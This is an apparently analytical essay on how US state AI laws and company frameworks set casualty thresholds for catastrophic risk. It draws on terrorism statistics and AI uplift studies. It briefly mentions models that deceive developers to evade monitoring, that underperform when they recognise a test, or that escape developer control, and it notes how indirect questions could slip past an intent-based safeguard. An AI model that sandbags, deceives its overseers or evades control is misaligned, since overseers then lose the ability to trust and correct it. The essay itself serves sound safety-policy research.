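An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the casualty level at more than 100 people, according to the State Assembly's analysis, and the original bill in the New York State Senate set it at 100 or more. Both states later lowered the level to more than 50. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's change as part of a wider revision that replaced the term "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". Halving the level makes about 2.6 times as many attacks qualify when only deaths are counted, and neither level matches a break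 in the data.

A casualty threshold can be arbitrary and still useful, just as a speed limit of 50 is better than none. A more serious objection is that a single threshold treats very different attacks alike. Half of the attacks that kill at least 50 people kill fewer than about 82, but the average for the group is 175 because a few kill thousands. A rule with one threshold would require the same precautions against an attack that kills 60 people as against one that kills 60,000.

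A casualty level can also miss harm spread over many attacks. The state laws count only harm from a single incident, and none of the definitions has a rule for when linked attacks count as one incident. If a model helped 100 people each kill 20 others, 2,000 people would die without any single incident reaching the level. This could matter more for AI than for most weapons, because many people can use one model at once. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no single-incident requirement, so it could cover such a series, although it does require the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

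### Judging size before an attack

A developer has to choose its safeguards before any attack, when investigators can't yet count the victims. The state laws deal with this by referring to a "foreseeable and material" risk, without giving a probability.

Of the 13,274 deadly attacks in RAND-MIPT, 103 killed more than 50 people, or about 1 in 130. If a 1 in 130 chance is material, a category set at more than 50 deaths covers help with almost any deadly attack. If it isn't, the developer needs some further reason to expect an unusually severe attack for the category to apply.

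The weapon is often the most useful thing a developer knows when it releases a model. Under the 2007 fits, a chemical or biological attack that harms anyone is about 37 times as likely as a bombing to cause 1,000 or more casualties. The target, the number of attackers and the amount of material also matter, but the developer may not know them yet. A company that set its categories purely by casualty level would still need something like weapon categories to estimate which requests could lead to casualties above that level.

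A casualty level is much easier to apply after an attack than before one. All three laws require developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer may not have a reliable count of serious injuries within three days, but it doesn't need an exact one unless the total is close to 50.

The same laws require reports of other incidents at far lower casualty levels. A developer must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, if this causes a single death or injury. It must also report some cases in which a model deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Lawmakers apparently saw these events as warnings of something worse, and a casualty count would miss such warnings.

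The probabilities are also least certain for the deadliest attacks. The power law and the stretched exponential compared at the start differ by about 17% in how many attacks they predict with 50 or more deaths, but by a factor of about 860 at 10,000 or more. A developer can check its estimates against the record of past attacks if it chooses a low casualty level, but at a high level it has to rely on a curve that the record can't confirm.

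### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold normally combines a severity with a likelihood, and a casualty level gives only the severity. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. None of the levels in the laws and frameworks above comes with a numerical limit on likelihood.

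Like the Frontier Model Forum, Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates of AI risk became more reliable.

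Regulators in other industries already combine severity and likelihood. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The American AI laws use almost the same casualty level but don't attach a probability to it.

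Applying that standard to an AI model shows why companies prefer to test capabilities. Judging by the 1968–2007 record, terrorists carry out about 2.6 attacks a year that kill 50 or more people. A model that made such attacks 0.008% more common would add a 1 in 5,000 chance of another one each year. No experiment or casualty record could detect an increase that small. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British limit was for a single industrial site, and a widely used AI model has users all over the world. But even a limit 100 times looser would require a developer to detect an increase of less than 1%.

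*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Borrowing from these industries seems reasonable for matters such as oversight and incident reporting, but is harder to justify for numerical limits on risk. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a valve or pump fails, but nobody has comparable data on how often people would use an AI model to kill.

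Koessler and colleagues' second step is to use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and developers can easily skip it. In August 2025, when xAI's casualty level was more than 100 deaths, the company required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In December it adopted California's level of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries but kept the limit of 1 in 20. Neither version of its policy explains how the answer rate relates to a number of deaths. The limit might be a good one, but the casualty level doesn't seem to have influenced it.

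*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, makes separate threshold recommendations for eight categories of risk, including CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, deception and discrimination. It advises developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since data are limited and capabilities change quickly. Some of the categories, such as discrimination, involve serious harm that a count of deaths would miss.

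### A casualty floor with weapon tests beneath it

A combined scheme uses a minimum casualty level to decide which hazards are severe enough to matter, then tests for particular weapons or capabilities. The state laws and OpenAI's frameworks all combine these two parts, but in different ways.

Under SB 53, harm to more than 50 people isn't enough. The model must also have done one of three things:

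- given expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's law and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same list.

These conditions remove much of the appeal of a casualty level. Under SB 53, a model's help with building the Oklahoma City truck bomb, which killed 168 people, or planning the 9/11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000, would not count as a catastrophic risk, because people were in charge and the weapons weren't CBRN. Expert-level help with the Tokyo sarin attack would count, although that attack killed far fewer people.

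The laws set no weapon requirement when an AI system acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a model took control of a fleet of trucks and drove them into a crowd could count, but teaching a person to do it would not.

Lawmakers may have left out conventional weapons because instructions for using them are easy to find. But the laws already exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Adding conventional weapons to the list would therefore make developers responsible only for help that goes beyond public sources, such as expert advice on why a large bomb failed to explode.

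OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a casualty floor to choose hazard categories. The company first asks whether an AI capability could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, then applies its other criteria and writes tests for the capabilities that meet them all. OpenAI acknowledges that many harms fall below this floor and says its other safety measures cover them. It chose a high floor so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Because the company reviews its categories periodically, it can add a new hazard without changing the floor.

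Nuclear weapons show that a hazard can clearly exceed a floor of thousands of deaths without being fully tracked. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a "Research Category", a group for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all of its criteria for tracking. If a model could give meaningful help with a nuclear or radiological threat, the company plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. This is a sensible way to handle a severe hazard that is hard to test, and better than leaving it out. However, the framework sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons but not for this category.

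OpenAI's other framework has a floor of more than 50 deaths, compared with thousands in the Preparedness Framework, but the tests are similar. For CBRN weapons, it uses three tiers, ranging from a minimal advantage over public information to enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The upper two tiers are worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. As with xAI, changing the casualty number has had little effect on what the company measures.

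A combined scheme could keep more of the advantages of a casualty level if exceeding the casualty floor were enough on its own for an attack to be covered. Weapon tests would still determine when a model needs special safeguards against, say, a biological attack. But a general rule would also cover requests for help with any attack that could plausibly exceed the floor, even if no test existed for the weapon.

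xAI used to have a rule somewhat like this. Its 2025 frameworks applied stronger safeguards to requests for step-by-step instructions for mass violence, without naming a weapon. The 2026 version applies them to requests that show an intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. The earlier rule was broader, but it would have worked mainly against people who revealed what they were planning. Someone who asked only about the structure of a building or the timing of flights could have got around it.

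A developer could also use more than one casualty floor, which would avoid treating 60 deaths like 60,000. SB 53 explicitly allows companies to use several tiers of capability thresholds. OpenAI's tiers already differ partly by severity, since it associates its Critical level for biological and chemical weapons with attacks that could kill millions of people. It requires strong safeguards before release at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

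Extending this to all weapons would require deciding how to handle a model that makes an attack with 1,000 deaths easier but doesn't help with any weapon on the list. Halting development would be hard to justify without a test that could show when the danger had passed. Closer monitoring and a requirement to report such cases would be easier to defend, because neither depends on predicting the death toll accurately.

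## What AI help would change in the distribution

Whether weapon categories or casualty levels work better depends partly on how AI help would change attacks. AI could help more people attack, make every attack more severe, make the most severe attacks relatively more common, or lead attackers to choose different weapons. Changes that affect ordinary attacks similarly can affect the largest ones very differently.

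### Four changes and their arithmetic

The simplest change is more attacks. If AI doubles their number and the new attackers resemble the existing ones, the number of attacks doubles at every level of severity.

Now suppose the number of attacks stays the same but each one kills twice as many people. An attack that would have killed x/2 people now kills x. Under a power law, this multiplies the number of attacks above any high death toll by 2^(α−1), which is about 2.6 when α is 2.4.

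A lower α has a larger effect at higher death tolls. If α falls from 2.4 to 2.2 and the number of attacks with at least 10 deaths stays the same, the number that kill at least x people rises by a factor of (x / 10)^0.2. The factor is 2.5 for 1,000 deaths and 4 for 10,000.

It might not take much AI help to lower α this far. In the planning model described earlier, where α = 1 + r/g, a 17% increase in g, the growth rate of severity, would lower α from 2.4 to 2.2. An AI system could have that effect if it sped up planning by the same amount without making plots fail any faster. This illustrates how sensitive the tail could be and is not a forecast.

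The fourth change is that some attackers switch weapons. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, 4,869 bombings harmed at least one person. Suppose that 1% of them, about 49, had been chemical or biological attacks. On the fitted curve for those weapons, 1.4% of attacks reach 5,000 casualties, so the switch adds 0.69 expected attacks of that size over 38 years. Without the switch, the curves for all weapons together give 0.82 such attacks, so the expected number nearly doubles.

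The table shows how many times more harm, and how many times more attacks above each level, each change would produce.

| Change | Total harm | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attacks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Every attack twice as severe | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| α falls from 2.4 to 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1% of bombings become chemical or biological | 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 2.2 |

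The first three rows count deaths in attacks that kill at least 10 people. The last row counts casualties, and its figure for total harm uses the average casualties recorded for each weapon.

A developer that looked only at total harm would rank a fall in α below a doubling in the number of attacks, even though the fall in α adds far more attacks that kill 10,000 or more people. It would probably overlook the switch between weapons.

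The best way to sort hazards depends on which of these changes AI causes. If AI mainly adds attackers who use all kinds of weapons, a short list of weapons or a high casualty threshold would miss most of the new attacks, and general safeguards against violent misuse would do more. If AI makes attacks deadlier whatever the weapon, for example through better planning, a casualty threshold works better than a list of weapons. The case for a high casualty threshold is strongest if α falls, and the case for weapon categories is strongest if attackers switch to weapons with heavier-tailed casualties.

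More attackers might not mean proportionally more large attacks. In the 2007 data, the growth in recorded attacks came mostly from less severe ones, and people who need an AI system's help to attack may be less competent than those who don't.

### Why the effect of switching weapons is so uncertain

The fits include only attacks with casualties, so the calculation for switching weapons assumes that all 49 switchers would harm someone. But only about 28% of the chemical and biological incidents in the RAND-MIPT database caused casualties.

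Many would-be attackers never obtain a weapon. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to acquire a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Of 48 individuals who sought biological agents, 10 succeeded. Righetti thinks these rates are probably too high, because successes are easier to observe than failures.

| Assumption about the 1% who switch | Increase in attacks with 5,000 or more casualties |
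|---|---|
| All harm someone, α = 1.3 | 186% |
| All harm someone, α = 1.5 | 83% |
| All harm someone, α = 1.7 | 20% |
| 28% harm someone, α = 1.5 | 23% |
| 45% obtain a weapon and 28% of those harm someone, α = 1.5 | 10% |

The last row may count some failures twice, because the two rates come from different databases. Even so, a plausible failure rate matters about as much as the uncertainty in α, and together they could reduce the increase to almost nothing. The 19 attacks also include those by Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with its own chemists and so a poor model for a bomber who switches weapons on an AI system's advice.

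However, AI might lower failure rates, which could increase the number of chemical and biological attacks with casualties even if no attackers switched weapons.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps novices succeed. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use the internet either with AI models (77 people) or without them (76 people). The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

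Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.06), and AI users tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

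If AI raised the frequency of chemical and biological attacks that cause casualties by a factor of 1.3 and left everything else unchanged, then on the 2007 fits, attacks with at least 10,000 casualties would become about 15% more common, and attacks with at least 1,000 about 3% more common. With the factor at the top of the interval, the increases would be about 63% and 13%. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because it applies a result from biology to a curve that comes mostly from chemical attacks.

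The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the core tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obstacles a real attacker would face, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project.

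Some participants may not have used the models well. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more heavily did no better in the cell culture task, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to improve performance.

### Computer tasks and developers' trials

AI helps novices much more with problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

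The 4.16 figure is probably an odds ratio, because the largest improvement on any one test was about fourfold and an average can't exceed the maximum. The study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Some participants found test questions online, and ten of the 57 alternated between working with and without AI.

The contrast with the laboratory trial is still informative because both studies used mid-2025 models. Those models could supply knowledge that novices lacked, but they didn't make novices much more successful at practical work. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so people with more practice might get more help from the same models.

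Developers have run their own trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises several by Anthropic, in which experts used AI to write plans. With Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, people scored 1.82 times as high as without AI. With Opus 4.5, released that November, they scored 1.97 times as high, just below the doubling Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful.

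These differences may be noise, because the trials were small and came without margins of error. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test. A plan that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic reported that no plan was both much better because of AI and likely to succeed.

The models have improved since the laboratory trial. Anterola and colleagues list scores on a test of practical virology knowledge that rise from about 35% for Opus 4 to about 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, compared with 22% for human experts. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about those in use at the end of 2026.

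### Quantitative models of AI-enabled attacks

To turn such results into estimates of harm, researchers break the risk down into factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They ask experts how AI would change each factor, then run simulations that combine these estimates, with their uncertainty, into an estimate of total harm.

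The first three parts affect how many attacks succeed, and the fourth affects how severe they are. AI can change several parts at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, points out that help with planning could increase both the number of capable attackers and the number of attempts each can make. An attack method that exists only because of AI is harder to include because it has no earlier rate to compare with.

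Righetti's model covers individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. It starts with the number of people who have relevant education and enough money, then multiplies by the chances that they could make a virus, could overcome practical obstacles and would try in a given year. It multiplies the result by the chance that a release causes an epidemic (about 20%) and by the deaths per epidemic (about 2.5 million).

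In the main AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus rises from 1% to 11%, and people without doctorates become twice as likely to try. The chance of a resulting epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave a median estimate of 8,000 for the same scenario.

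These central figures are medians. Because the uncertainty is so lopsided, the mean is much higher, about four times the median if the uncertainty is roughly log-normal.

In this scenario, AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier. For terrorism as a whole, that means a shift towards a weapon with a far heavier tail. In the model, AI help adds less than one epidemic per century but 12,000 expected deaths a year, compared with about 1,000 a year from all the attacks in the 2007 data. If the estimate is anywhere near correct, biological weapons need their own hazard category.

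Righetti's scenario requires a trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides a partial check. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a standard 95% interval for the difference from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The tasks and participants weren't quite the same as in the scenario, but mid-2025 models probably fell short of it.

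Anterola and colleagues tried to build a similar model to set a common threshold for biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success all have to rely on expert judgement. They recommend asking experts to estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, especially the practical stages where most attempts would fail.

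They suggest that AI help with planning and information matters little as long as these practical stages remain hard. This is true of the absolute risk, but the relative increase can still be large. In their formula, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If one stage has a 1% chance, raising another from 50% to 100% still doubles the overall chance, from 0.5% to 1%. A threshold based on relative uplift, like the doubling they give as an example, should therefore count gains at every stage.

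Their model of cybercrime shows a different pattern. It estimates that the most capable AI models would add about $68 billion of damage a year if anyone could use them. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, and most of it comes from incidents far too small to count as catastrophes. The figures rest largely on the researchers' assumptions, and the model leaves out AI's benefits for defence. But if the pattern is right, a threshold for damage in a single incident would miss most of the added harm.

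### When attackers switch weapons

Terrorists often switch methods when one becomes harder. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied transnational attacks between 1968 and 1988 and found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger defences at American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations increased. *After 9/11* (Enders and Sandler, 2005) found that hostage-takings, which are complicated to organise, had become a smaller share of attacks, while simpler bombings had become a larger share of the deadly ones.

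They attribute this to terrorists weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each method. When one method becomes harder, attackers tend to switch to another, but they have fewer alternatives if every method becomes harder. By the same logic, an AI system that made only one weapon easier to use would draw attackers towards that weapon.

This evidence is mostly about hijackings, hostage-taking and bombings, so it is a weaker guide to what people would do if they couldn't make a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo's switch from biological agents to sarin is a closer example. Righetti assumes that only about a third of the people who spend at least a month on a biological weapon would continue for three months, and 8% for a year, plausibly because explosives are easier.

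Safeguards that cover only chemical and biological weapons could therefore lead some attackers to use bombs instead. The table compares the two choices using the 2007 fits. It assumes that 28% of chemical and biological attempts harm someone, and that every bombing does, to account for bombs being easier.

| Casualties | Chance per chemical or biological attempt | Chance per bombing |
|---|---|---|
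| 50 or more | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 or more | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.3% | 0.003% |

For attacks with at least 1,000 casualties, the safeguards would reduce the risk about tenfold even if every attacker switched. At 100 casualties they would make no difference, and at 50 they could increase the risk. Guarding only some weapons is a reasonable policy for preventing the largest attacks but a poor one for preventing attacks that harm 50 or 100 people. This is a problem for the state laws described earlier, which combine a low casualty threshold with a weapon list limited to CBRN.

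The comparison leaves out attackers who give up. Including them would make the safeguards look better at every level. It also assumes that AI gives no help with bombs. If a model refused to help with chemical weapons but gave useful advice on explosives, switching to explosives would be easier and the bombings might be deadlier.

### Telling the changes apart

Analysts can't tell from counts of large attacks alone whether attacks have become more common or deadlier. Doubling the severity of every attack would have the same effect on the tail as making attacks 2.6 times as common, because neither change alters the tail exponent α. Analysts would also need to count small and failed attacks to see whether the number of attempts or the typical death toll had risen.

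A fall in α would make larger attacks more common relative to smaller ones. If α fell from 2.4 to 2.2, the share of attacks with at least 10 deaths that kill 100 or more people would rise from about 4% to about 6%. Detecting that change would take about 200 attacks with at least 10 deaths, or eight years at the 1968–2007 rate, even if the earlier α were known exactly. Showing that AI caused the change would be harder still, because a much larger shift in α coincided with a change in how researchers compiled the RAND-MIPT data.

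Switching between weapons should be easier to spot. If 1% of bombers switched to chemical or biological weapons and each of them harmed someone, the number of such attacks with casualties in the 2007 data would rise from 19 to 68. Analysts would probably notice that increase long before any attack harmed 5,000 people. Counting failed attempts would give an even earlier warning. Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports that California and the European Union require will help with such estimates.

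Real-world records are most useful for testing models of frequent attacks. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something is wrong. This test is practical for cybercrime, but testing Righetti's estimate of less than one additional epidemic per century would take centuries.

Experiments are the only realistic source of evidence about rare attacks, and most have measured only whether people succeed or how well they plan. The laboratory trial also measured time, which matters for α because faster planning could make the tail heavier. AI users finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, but the other tasks showed no clear difference. To study severity and weapon choice, researchers could let experienced teams choose their own method of attack on paper, with and without AI, and ask experts to judge how likely each plan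 was to work and how many people it could harm. They could publish the overall results without the plans.
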